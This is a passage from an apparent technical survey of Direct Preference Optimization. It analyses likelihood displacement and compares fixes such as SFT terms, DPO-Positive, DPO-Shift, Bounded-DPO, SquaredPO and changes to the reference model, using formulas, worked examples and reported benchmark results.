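The strength of the term depends on $\alpha$ and on whether the code divides the log-probability by response length. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* does, so $\alpha=1$ gives the log-probability of a 200-token response a weight of 0.005. Code that only sums over tokens gives it a weight of 1. The table compares several settings with the weight that DPO's own gradient puts on the preferred response, which starts at 0.05 when beta is 0.1 and shrinks as the gap grows.

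| SFT term for a 200-token response | Weight | Gap at which it overtakes DPO's push (nats) | Largest possible average fall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$, summed | 1 | from the start | 0.69 |
| $\alpha=0.2$, summed | 0.2 | from the start | 3.5 |
| $\alpha=1$, averaged | 0.005 | 29 | 139 |
| $\alpha=0.2$, averaged | 0.001 | 46 | 693 |
| $\alpha=0.005\beta$, summed | 0.0005 | 53 | 1,386 |

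The last column shows how far the preferred responses' log-probability can fall on average. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 and cannot go below zero, so it can improve by at most 0.693. If the combined loss ends lower than it started, the SFT weight times the average fall cannot exceed 0.693. The SFT term therefore sets a floor, but with averaging the floor is too low to constrain much.

*Rethinking DPO* argues that with $\alpha$ at 1 and beta at 0.1, the SFT term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. This is true when the SFT term is summed over tokens. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* uses the same values but averages the term over tokens, so for a 200-token response its push is only a tenth of DPO's at the start of training.

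The effect of a fixed coefficient also changes during a run. For the earlier pair of entangled gradients, with lengths 3 and 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, let $c$ be DPO's push $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$. The preferred response becomes more likely only if the SFT weight exceeds $0.2c$. Above $0.48c$ the dispreferred response becomes more likely too, and above $1.9c$ the gap narrows. Since $c$ shrinks during training, a constant weight can cross all three thresholds. With a weight of 0.005 and these gradients held fixed, the preferred response's likelihood would fall until the gap reached 11 nats and then rise. The dispreferred response's likelihood would start rising at 21.5 nats, and the gap would settle near 36. So the SFT term can also limit the gap when the responses share much of their gradient.

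### The case for the term: reasoning from a weak start

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* provides the best-known evidence for the term. The experiment started from Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, and sampled 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Pairing solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The experiment used a similar procedure for the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the competition problems of MATH. The table gives test accuracy in percent after one round of training.

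| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The term raised DPO's score on GSM8K by 11.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone reached 65.2%, so imitation of correct solutions doesn't explain the whole gain. SFT before DPO didn't help, so the term has to act during preference optimization.

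The log-probability curves suggest why DPO with an SFT term beat SFT alone on GSM8K. SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, because the two have much in common. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

The other two tasks complicate this explanation. On MATH, SFT alone accounts for most of the improvement, and the combined loss adds only 0.9 points. Plain DPO did not improve the model on MATH even though the log-probability of the preferred responses rose slightly, so likelihood displacement can't be the reason it failed there. On ARC-Challenge, where the log-probability also rose slightly, DPO captured most of the gain without the added likelihood term.

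The data also helped keep training stable, because the model had written nearly all the responses itself and both responses in a pair usually started out likely. The paper leaves open whether the term is necessary for responses from other sources.

### The case against: a strong start

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found that the same term can lower accuracy. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve math problems using a Python interpreter. For their main model, they ran three epochs of SFT on solutions that use Python, then three rounds of DPO, sampling new solutions before each round. For a second comparison, they ran only 100 steps of SFT, enough for the model to learn to call Python, and then one round of DPO.

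| Start | Test | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with the SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs of SFT, three rounds of DPO | GSM8K | 77.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| | MATH | 46.1 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps of SFT, one round of DPO | GSM8K | 50.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| | MATH | 23.7 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

Adding the term raised the GSM8K score by 3.2 points from the weak start and lowered it by 2.2 from the strong start. Differences this large are not far outside chance on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, but the MATH scores moved in the same direction both times. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the starting model is substantially underfitted. Llama-2-70B-chat fit that description because it had no prior fine-tuning on the task.

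In the strong-start run, the model trained with the term assigned higher likelihood to preferred responses but was less accurate. At step 200 of the third round, preferred responses had an average log-probability of −126 nats with the term and −166 without it. Dispreferred responses averaged −222 with the term and −350 without it, so the term also roughly halved the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses.

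Xiong and colleagues think that the term narrows the range of solutions the model writes. This does extra harm in a multi-round method, because the next round needs varied samples to learn from. With the term, the best model came from the second round. The weak-start comparison had only one round as well as a different starting model, so it could not show this harm, and a three-round run from the weak start might have ended differently.

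In this setting, lowering the learning rate was an alternative to adding the SFT term. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, plain DPO destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps. At $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$, with responses from the current model, plain DPO improved the model. If a paper reports a gain from the SFT term at only one learning rate, the reason may therefore be that the rate was too high for plain DPO.

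### The strongest defence: an adversarial reward model

The best argument for the SFT term is that it follows from a sensible objective. As the first section described, Liu and colleagues derive it by seeking the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model the data allow. Beta, they add, can only rescale a pair's gradient, while the SFT term changes its direction, so adjusting beta is no substitute for the term.

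Their theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy that the data cover well. With $N$ preference pairs, the shortfall in true expected reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward lies between zero and a bound $R$ and belongs to the class of reward models under consideration.
- The data cover both the comparison policy and the baseline responses that the SFT term imitates. They need not cover every policy.
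- The class of reward models is compact and satisfies a condition close to convexity, which allows the order of the two optimizations to be swapped. Linear reward models can meet this condition, but large neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class.
- Training finds the exact optimum, with beta and the coefficient shrinking as the dataset grows.

The bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,300 when $R$ is 5. With 60,000 pairs, and with the terms for coverage and reward-class complexity both set to one, the bound allows a shortfall of about 112, even though no policy can fall short by more than 5. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the correction but gives little information about how well a particular run will do.

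Liu and colleagues chose the coefficient by performance on held-out data, not from the theorem. They used $\eta = 0.005$, which makes the term's weight 1% of DPO's push at the start of training (the last row of the first table, if beta is 0.1). Even so, the preferred responses stayed noticeably more likely than under DPO in both of their model series.

The benefits were modest. GPT-4 preferred the model with the term to the DPO model in 56% of comparisons for one series and 54% for the other, with 150 prompts each. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% in the first series and from 15.4% to 15.5% in the second.

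The derivation also helps explain the worse results when training starts from a strong model. Xiong and colleagues point out that an adversarial reward model protects against rewards that the data do not support. When a program checks the final answer to a math problem, the reward has fewer errors, so this caution may do more harm than good.

### Penalties inside the sigmoid

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Again write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the two log-ratios, so that $h=a_w-a_l$. The loss, in the form that *Rethinking DPO* gives, is

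$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[a_w-a_l-\lambda\max(0,-a_w)\big]\Big)$$

When $a_w$ is positive, this is the DPO loss. When $a_w$ is negative, the expression in square brackets becomes

$$(1+\lambda)\,a_w-a_l$$

If the preferred response's log-probability falls by one nat, this expression falls by $1+\lambda$. The expression and the loss return to their old values if the dispreferred response's log-probability then falls by $1+\lambda$ nats. Without the penalty, a fall of one nat would be enough. Because the dispreferred response's log-probability has no lower limit, it can fall far enough to offset any drop in the preferred response's log-probability, so the penalty sets no floor at the optimum.

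P2 shows that a policy can offset the penalty by making the dispreferred response slightly less likely per token. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty raises P2's loss from 0.493 to 1.706. To get back to 0.493, the policy has to make the dispreferred response another 19.6 nats less likely, which in a 200-token response means making each token about 9% less likely. With $\lambda$ at 50, the required drop is 196 nats, but the small GPT-2 run in the section on training curves lowered its dispreferred responses by almost that much.

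The penalty still changes the path of training. When the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, its gradient has $1+\lambda$ times the weight of the dispreferred response's gradient. In the entangled example, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 makes the preferred response more likely on the next step. *Rethinking DPO* reports that DPO-Positive made the preferred responses more likely in the Qwen run and stayed close to the reference model. In a toy problem with four possible responses per prompt, it kept the probabilities of preferred responses from falling but hardly raised some of them, and unlabelled responses gained probability.

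Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, change the exchange rate everywhere, not only below the reference probability. They multiply the dispreferred log-ratio by a factor $s$ slightly below one:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[a_w-s\,a_l]\big)$$

Offsetting a one-nat fall in the preferred response's log-probability now requires a fall of $1/s$ nats in the dispreferred response's, or 1.05 nats when $s$ is 0.95. The loss differs only slightly between P1 and P2, at 0.501 and 0.510 respectively.

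They prove that one step of this method changes the preferred log-probability, relative to a DPO step, by $1-s$ times a weighted inner product of the two gradients. This product was positive for 71% of test pairs in UltraFeedback, so scaling down the dispreferred term usually leaves the preferred response more likely than a DPO step would. The same step usually reduces the margin between the responses, so the method is a trade-off.

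If both responses lose one nat of log-probability, the expression in square brackets changes by $s-1$, so the loss rises when $s$ is below one and falls when $s$ is above one. With $s$ above one, the policy can therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making both responses less likely. When Yang and colleagues set $s$ to 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. In standard DPO, $s$ equals one, and an equal fall in both responses leaves the loss unchanged.

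Small changes in $s$ had large effects on likelihood. With $s$ at 0.95, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the difference is 1.45 nats per token, or 289 nats over 200 tokens.

Fixing $s$ at 0.95 did not improve scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions graded by a model. Llama 3-8B scored 6.44, against 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with either method. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings for each model, including some that changed $s$ during training. Seven settings beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, but only two beat it on both. With that many attempts, we would expect some to beat DPO by chance.

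### A bound on the dispreferred response's influence

Bounded-DPO, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, limits how much a loss can gain from the dispreferred response. It replaces that response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\mu\,\pi(y_l\mid x)+(1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With the default $\mu = 0.5$, the mixture keeps half of the reference probability even if the policy gives the dispreferred response zero probability. The policy can therefore gain at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, by making that response less likely.

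A floor follows directly. At the start, the mixture equals the reference probability. If the loss on a pair is below its starting value, then

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\;\ge\;\frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;\ge\;1-\mu$$

With $\mu$ at 0.5, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability, the same floor as a summed SFT term with $\alpha$ at 1. The proof covers a single pair whose loss never rises. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, and that pair's preferred response then has no floor.

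The table shows how these losses score P1 and P2 at beta 0.1, and how far the dispreferred response's log-probability must fall to offset a one-nat fall in the preferred response's.

| Loss | P1 | P2 | Fall that cancels one nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.493 | 0.493 | 1 nat |
| DPO-Shift, $s=0.95$ | 0.501 | 0.510 | 1.05 nats |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.493 | 1.706 | 6 nats below the reference probability |
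| Bounded-DPO, $\mu=0.5$ | 0.627 | 0.867 | possible only within the floor |
| DPO with a summed SFT term, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.514 | 1.435 | possible only within the floor |

The change that gives Bounded-DPO its floor also makes it learn much less from dispreferred responses. At the start of training, the gradient of the dispreferred response has half the weight of the preferred one. Once the dispreferred response's log-likelihood has fallen by three nats, the relative weight is about 5%. A 200-token response falls that far when each token becomes 1.5% less likely. From then on, the method is close to supervised training on the preferred response, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely. This shrinking weight probably explains why the Qwen run stayed closer to the reference model with Bounded-DPO than with a constant SFT term.

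On IFEval, which has 541 instructions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO, 26.5 with DPO-Positive, 26.0 with the SFT term and 25.3 with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored highest with Bounded-DPO, at 74.3, compared with 73.5 with the SFT term. It scored lowest with DPO-Positive, at 72.5. Each configuration ran only once, and one point corresponds to about five instructions, so the ranking is uncertain.

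### Judging each response on its own

Several other methods compare each response with a fixed level, or anchor, sometimes instead of comparing the two responses with each other. The loss then changes when the likelihoods of both responses fall together. PRO belongs to the same broad family and uses the reference model's probabilities as its anchor.

Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) has the most explicit anchors. It adds two squared terms that pull the preferred log-ratio towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the dispreferred one towards $-1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are 5 nats above and 5 nats below the reference model. These terms specify the level of each log-ratio, whereas IPO specifies only the difference between them. But the level is a convention, and a preferred response that the reference model already gives a probability of 0.45 cannot rise by 5 nats.

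Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) treats each response as an example to accept or reject. For a pair, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta a_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta a_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta a_l)$$

The first two terms balance when $\sigma(\beta a_w)$ is two thirds. At beta 0.1, this gives the preferred response a target log-probability 6.9 nats above its value under the reference model. The loss sets no lower limit on the log-probability of the dispreferred response.

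Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. It compares the log-ratio of each good or bad response with a moving anchor, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Anchored preference optimization (APO) has two main versions. The first raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, for data in which the preferred response is better than what the model would write. The second lowers both likelihoods, for data in which the model is already better than the preferred response. In the second version, a drop in the preferred response's likelihood during training is intended, though it would usually be a warning sign.

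KTO and the first version of APO pass each response through a sigmoid without taking a logarithm, so their anchors are weakest when a response has moved furthest from the reference. At beta 0.1, the slope of APO's term for a preferred response that has lost 100 nats is about 5,500 times smaller than at the reference level. Raising the response's likelihood would still lower the loss, but the gradient is so small that training barely raises it. For such a response, NCA keeps a nearly constant upward push, and Cal-DPO's push grows with the distance.

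Xiong and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on four models in their math setting. On GSM8K, KTO was within 0.6 points of DPO for three models and 1.8 points behind for the fourth. On MATH, it tied DPO for one model and trailed for the other three. They suspect that the likelihood of preferred responses can rise under KTO because good and bad responses aren't paired, so the bad ones don't dominate every batch. If that likelihood did rise in these runs, it brought no clear gain in accuracy over DPO.

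### Changing the penalty in the objective

SquaredPO keeps the preferred response likely by changing the penalty in the RLHF objective, so it needs no added term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* starts from a larger family of penalties that includes KL. Each penalty averages some function $f$ of the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's responses. For KL, $f(\rho)=\rho\log\rho$, which is lowest at a ratio of 0.37 rather than at one.

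This matters because the DPO loss also solves a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only labelled responses. If some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, every solution of that weaker problem gives each labelled response at most 37% of its reference probability. The paper calls a penalty displacement-resistant if its lowest point is where the ratio of policy probability to reference probability is one or more. This condition is necessary to rule out such a forced drop, but the paper doesn't prove that it is sufficient to prevent displacement.

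SquaredPO uses $f(\rho)=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, which is lowest at one. The implicit reward becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{\rho}\,\log\rho$$

This is DPO's implicit reward with an adaptive beta that grows as a response becomes less likely. According to the paper, the larger beta holds a response more firmly to the reference model as its likelihood falls.

The formula also suggests a simpler reason for the stability. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability and beta is 0.01, as in the experiments, DPO's loss falls to 0.05 only when the dispreferred response has lost 300 nats of log-probability. SquaredPO reaches the same loss after a fall of about 4.3 nats, and its gradient then fades. The labelled pair alone still does not rule out bad policies. At this beta, the SquaredPO loss is 0.165 for P1 and practically zero for P2, so P2 even scores better.

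Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely overall under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. For a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, far fewer of the responses that fell in the first epoch kept falling under DPO (35.57%), and 1.64% did under SquaredPO.

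The table shows how the stability affected performance on 512 held-out posts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons with the starting model that the method won, as judged by GPT-4. Chi-squared preference optimization is the method from the previous section that adds $\rho$ to its implicit reward.

| Epochs | DPO | Chi-squared | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
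| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO did not collapse as DPO did, but it never clearly improved on the starting model. The comparison would also be more convincing if DPO had been tuned. All methods used the same beta, a standard value for DPO, even though that value implies very different gaps across methods. DPO might have collapsed much later with a larger beta.

SquaredPO's adaptive beta can become too large for the computer to represent, so the code caps the logarithm of $1/\rho$ at 50. The paper reports that the cap made little difference to the learning curves in preliminary runs.

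### How model developers combine the fixes

Developers of large models often combine a likelihood term with masking, which removes certain tokens from the loss. Masking can be a stabilizing trick or a consequence of the objective, depending on who or what wrote the tokens.

When a model uses a tool, the transcript contains text that the model did not write, such as the output of a Python program. Xiong and colleagues derive DPO for this setting and find that such text should not contribute to the loss, because the policy has no control over it. Across four models, masking this text raised GSM8K scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points and MATH scores by 1.2 to 2.4 points, compared with treating the whole transcript as the model's response.

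Formatting tokens are different because the model writes some of them, including the one that ends its response. The Llama 3 team masked header and end-of-response tokens from the loss in both responses after seeing models trained without the mask repeat text at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. They hypothesized that the loss pushes the likelihood of a token common to both responses up in one and down in the other. Yuan and colleagues found the same conflict for shared words after the point where two responses differ.

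Meta combined this mask with its SFT term, and the TeleChat2 team later did the same. Ant Group's report on its Ling models describes a similar combination. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (2024) also used an SFT term, according to *Rethinking DPO*. Hugging Face instead trained SmolLM3 with APO in 2025.

The mask and the SFT term depend on each other. Once the mask removes the end token from the preference loss, two policies can have the same loss even if one ends its answers properly and the other never stops. Even without the mask, the preference loss doesn't determine the absolute likelihood of responses. In the Llama 3 recipe, the SFT term both keeps preferred responses likely and preserves the format of the model's answers. Removing the SFT term while keeping the mask would therefore test more than the effect of likelihood displacement.

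## Choosing, updating or removing the reference model

Most of the fixes so far keep the reference model as a frozen copy of the starting model. The reference is best known as the point from which the KL penalty measures drift, but it also sets a separate target for each training pair. Replacing, updating or dropping it therefore changes what the loss rewards.

### A separate target for every pair

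Write the log-odds of a pair under the policy as

$$\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

and let $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity under the reference model. The log-ratio gap is the difference between the two, so the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\delta_\pi-\beta\delta_{\text{ref}})$$

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, call $\beta\delta_{\text{ref}}$ an implicit margin that differs from pair to pair. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer $y_w$, the best log-odds for the policy are

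$$\delta^*=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reference model sets the starting point for each pair, and beta sets how far the policy should move from it.

Suppose the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 30 nats. With beta at 0.1, training goes like this:

| Policy's log-odds (nats) | Gap h (nats) | DPO loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
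| −10 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the loss has fallen by more than 80%, but the policy still makes the dispreferred response 22,000 times more likely than the preferred one. If the reference favours the preferred response by 30 nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly from the start, yet the pair's initial loss is 0.693 and its weight is 0.50.

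Log-probability differences of 30 nats are ordinary, since 43 extra tokens with probability 0.5 each produce a difference of about that size. A reference model can therefore assign a higher probability to the worse response just because it is shorter. This ranking does not mean that the model will write the worse response, since it has almost no chance of producing either of two specific long texts.

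Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, gives the reference its own coefficient:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\delta_\pi-\beta_{\text{ref}}\,\delta_{\text{ref}})$$

Cho's reason is that two reference models can rank every pair the same way and still set very different margins if one is more confident. DPO forces the two coefficients to be equal, so it cannot correct for that confidence. The table shows, for a beta of 0.1, how the second coefficient changes a pair's weight at the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference.

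| $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ | Reference favours the dispreferred response by 30 nats | Reference favours the preferred response by 30 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With a large coefficient, the model learns mostly from pairs that the reference already orders correctly. DPO's logistic loss gives every pair a weight of 0.50 at the start. Cho suspects that DPO behaves almost like the large-coefficient case and learns very little at first, but this is true of the hinge loss in Cho's analysis, which starts at zero.

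### When the loss falls and the order stays wrong

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* builds a theory on pairs like the one in the first table. It identifies an implicit assumption in DPO, namely that the policy that solves the RLHF objective gives the preferred response the higher probability on every training pair. Because that policy's log-odds are $\delta_{\text{ref}}+(r_w-r_l)/\beta$, the assumption holds only if

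$$\delta_{\text{ref}}>-\frac{r_w-r_l}{\beta}$$

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 30 nats lower than the rejected one. The optimal policy then makes the preferred response more likely only if its reward is higher by more than 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means more than 95% of annotators must prefer it.

The paper then defines an "undesirable solution space" of policies with $\delta_{\text{ref}}<\delta_\pi<0$. These policies have a lower DPO loss than the reference model but still favour the dispreferred response. The paper proves that such policies exist whenever the assumption fails, but in fact they exist whenever the reference favours the dispreferred response at all. It also proves that the gradient weakens as the policy approaches the point where it would start to favour the preferred response.

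"Slow" describes policies in this region more accurately than the paper's "trapped", because the gradient never changes direction. Under the simple gradient descent calculation from the section on which solutions the loss accepts, moving from −30 to −10 nats takes about 840 units of training, and moving from −10 to 0 takes another 1,370. If the reference favours the worse response by 100 nats, reaching equal odds takes 2.2 million units, more than any real run would provide.

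The main theorem makes the stronger claim that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the assumption holds on every pair, but the proof doesn't establish this. Its argument that the objectives differ when the assumption fails is that raising the policy's log-odds above the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss. But this happens on any pair with one label, whether or not the assumption holds, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the policy's and the reference model's log-odds grows. If the loss instead averages over true preference probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap that minimizes it equals the reward difference divided by beta, so DPO and RLHF agree even where the assumption fails.

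According to an appendix to the paper, RLHF also favours the worse response in these cases, and this is the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty. In our example, if 88% of annotators prefer $y_w$, its reward is higher by 2 and the RLHF optimum is exactly −10 nats. The policy in the second row of the first table would then be the correct solution, although it looks half-trained. The paper's more lasting finding is that neither a low DPO loss nor an exact solution of the RLHF objective guarantees that the policy ranks the responses in each pair as annotators do.

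The paper reports that 45.5% of pairs in an UltraFeedback-based dataset violate the assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at beta 0.1. This figure depends on how the paper scales rewards. The average reward lead was only 0.02, or 0.20 nats after dividing by beta, which means annotators would prefer the better response 50.5% of the time. That lead is small compared with the spread of the reference's log-odds, which had a standard deviation of 47 nats, so the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs on which the reference favours the dispreferred response. If the log-odds were roughly normally distributed, a reward lead of 2 on every pair would cut the violation rate to about 30%.

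### Adding a margin where the reference is wrong

The paper's remedy adds the policy's average log-odds, multiplied by a strength $\kappa$, to the RLHF objective. The solution depends on the optimal policy's own probabilities, so the paper substitutes the reference model's and obtains

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h-\kappa\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

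It proves that a large enough $\kappa$ makes the optimal policy favour the preferred response on every training pair.

The formula is hard to apply as printed. For two 200-token responses whose tokens each have probability 0.5, the margin at $\kappa=0.25$ is about $10^{60}$, too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. The experiments used this value of $\kappa$, so they presumably averaged probabilities over tokens or used the constant margin that an appendix suggests. The bound on the substitution error also requires $\kappa$ below 0.018 at beta 0.1.

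The best evidence for the remedy comes from experiments with deliberately bad reference models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then used that model as both the starting point and the reference for training on the rest. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, while the constrained loss reached 24% to 28%. With the ordinary reference model, the win rates were much closer, at 26.6% and 25.1%.

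The paper also derives a stricter version that requires the policy's log-odds to exceed a minimum $m$ on every pair. When its smoothing is sharp, this version is DPO with $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ replaced by $\max(\delta_{\text{ref}},m)$. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same clip with $m=0$ and calls it HyPO. In the example, at policy log-odds of −10 nats, the clip raises the loss from 0.127 to 1.313 and the weight from 0.12 to 0.73.

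The two papers report conflicting results on how well clipping works. *Conditional Equivalence* never tested its stricter version, but its baseline with a reference clipped at zero scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0% for the constrained loss. Yuan, Yu and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO under identical settings on Llama-3-8B. HyPO ordered 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons. Their headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also includes a stronger reference model and an extra margin of 10 nats. On the two Llama-3 models, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing both extras reduced that advantage by 4.2 points, so the clip accounts for about half the gain.

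Clipping treats the reference as wrong whenever it disagrees with the label. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can amplify wrong labels. Clipping can also strengthen the bias towards long answers, because the reference often assigns a higher probability to the dispreferred response only because it is shorter. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate was 16.5 points higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only 3.8 points higher, as we would expect if its answers had become longer.

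### Keeping a frozen copy of the starting model

With a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference, every gap starts at zero and always measures movement from that model. The remaining choice is beta. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback at several values of beta. The table's score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Reward accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs with a positive gap, and policy accuracy is the percentage where the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

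| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral reward accuracy | Mistral policy accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6 | 70.4 | degenerate | 68.0 |

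At the common beta of 0.1, reward accuracy on Mistral is 72%, but the policy ranks only half the pairs correctly. Training logs often include only reward accuracy. A lower beta raises policy accuracy because it lets the policy move further from the reference's log-odds.

Policy accuracy is a poor goal in itself, though. It is highest at beta 0.005, where the Mistral model scores worse than at 0.1 and the Tulu model breaks down. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that lower beta produced more extreme changes on a few tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and responses became longer. DPO's penalty applies to whole responses and does little to prevent a large change in one token.

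### Using a stronger model as the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan also replaced the frozen copy with a stronger model, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.6 on the same benchmark) or Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4). The table shows the best result for each combination.

| Model in training | Reference model | Best score | Best beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Frozen copy | 16.3 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.3 | 1 |
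| Mistral 7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.4 | 0.01 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Frozen copy | 10.5 | 0.02 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.9 | 1 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 11.2 | 1 |

A stronger reference model doesn't always give better results. The 70-billion-parameter model was the stronger of the two references, but Mistral did slightly worse with it than with a frozen copy of itself. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained. Mistral 7B did best with a reference built on the same base model, and Tulu 2, which comes from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from only four combinations and Tulu 2 gained only 0.7 points.

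A stronger reference can pass its knowledge on to the policy, and a benchmark score doesn't separate this from learning from the preference labels. At beta 1, the policy's best log-odds for a pair with 90% agreement differ from the reference's by only 2.2 nats, so training partly consists of copying how the stronger model ranks each pair. Mistral 7B ended up at 20.3, almost exactly its reference's score. A paper that uses a stronger reference should compare the result with a model trained directly on that reference's responses.

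The training curves also need to be read differently because the policy no longer starts as a copy of the reference. The initial gap is rarely zero, and the initial loss is rarely 0.693. A positive gap may only mean that the two models disagreed before training. Subtracting the gap at the first step shows how much the policy has moved.

### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, replace the reference during training and call the method TR-DPO, for "trust region". In a soft update, they mix some of the policy's parameters into the reference after every step:

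$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\pi+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

In a hard update, they copy the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. No gradient passes through the reference in either version.

They argue that the loss flattens as the gap grows, so if the preferred responses have started to become less likely, training can hardly reverse the fall. Resetting the reference brings the gap back to zero and restores the curvature of the loss. In a small artificial problem, DPO moved probability to responses outside the training data, while both kinds of update reduced their probability.

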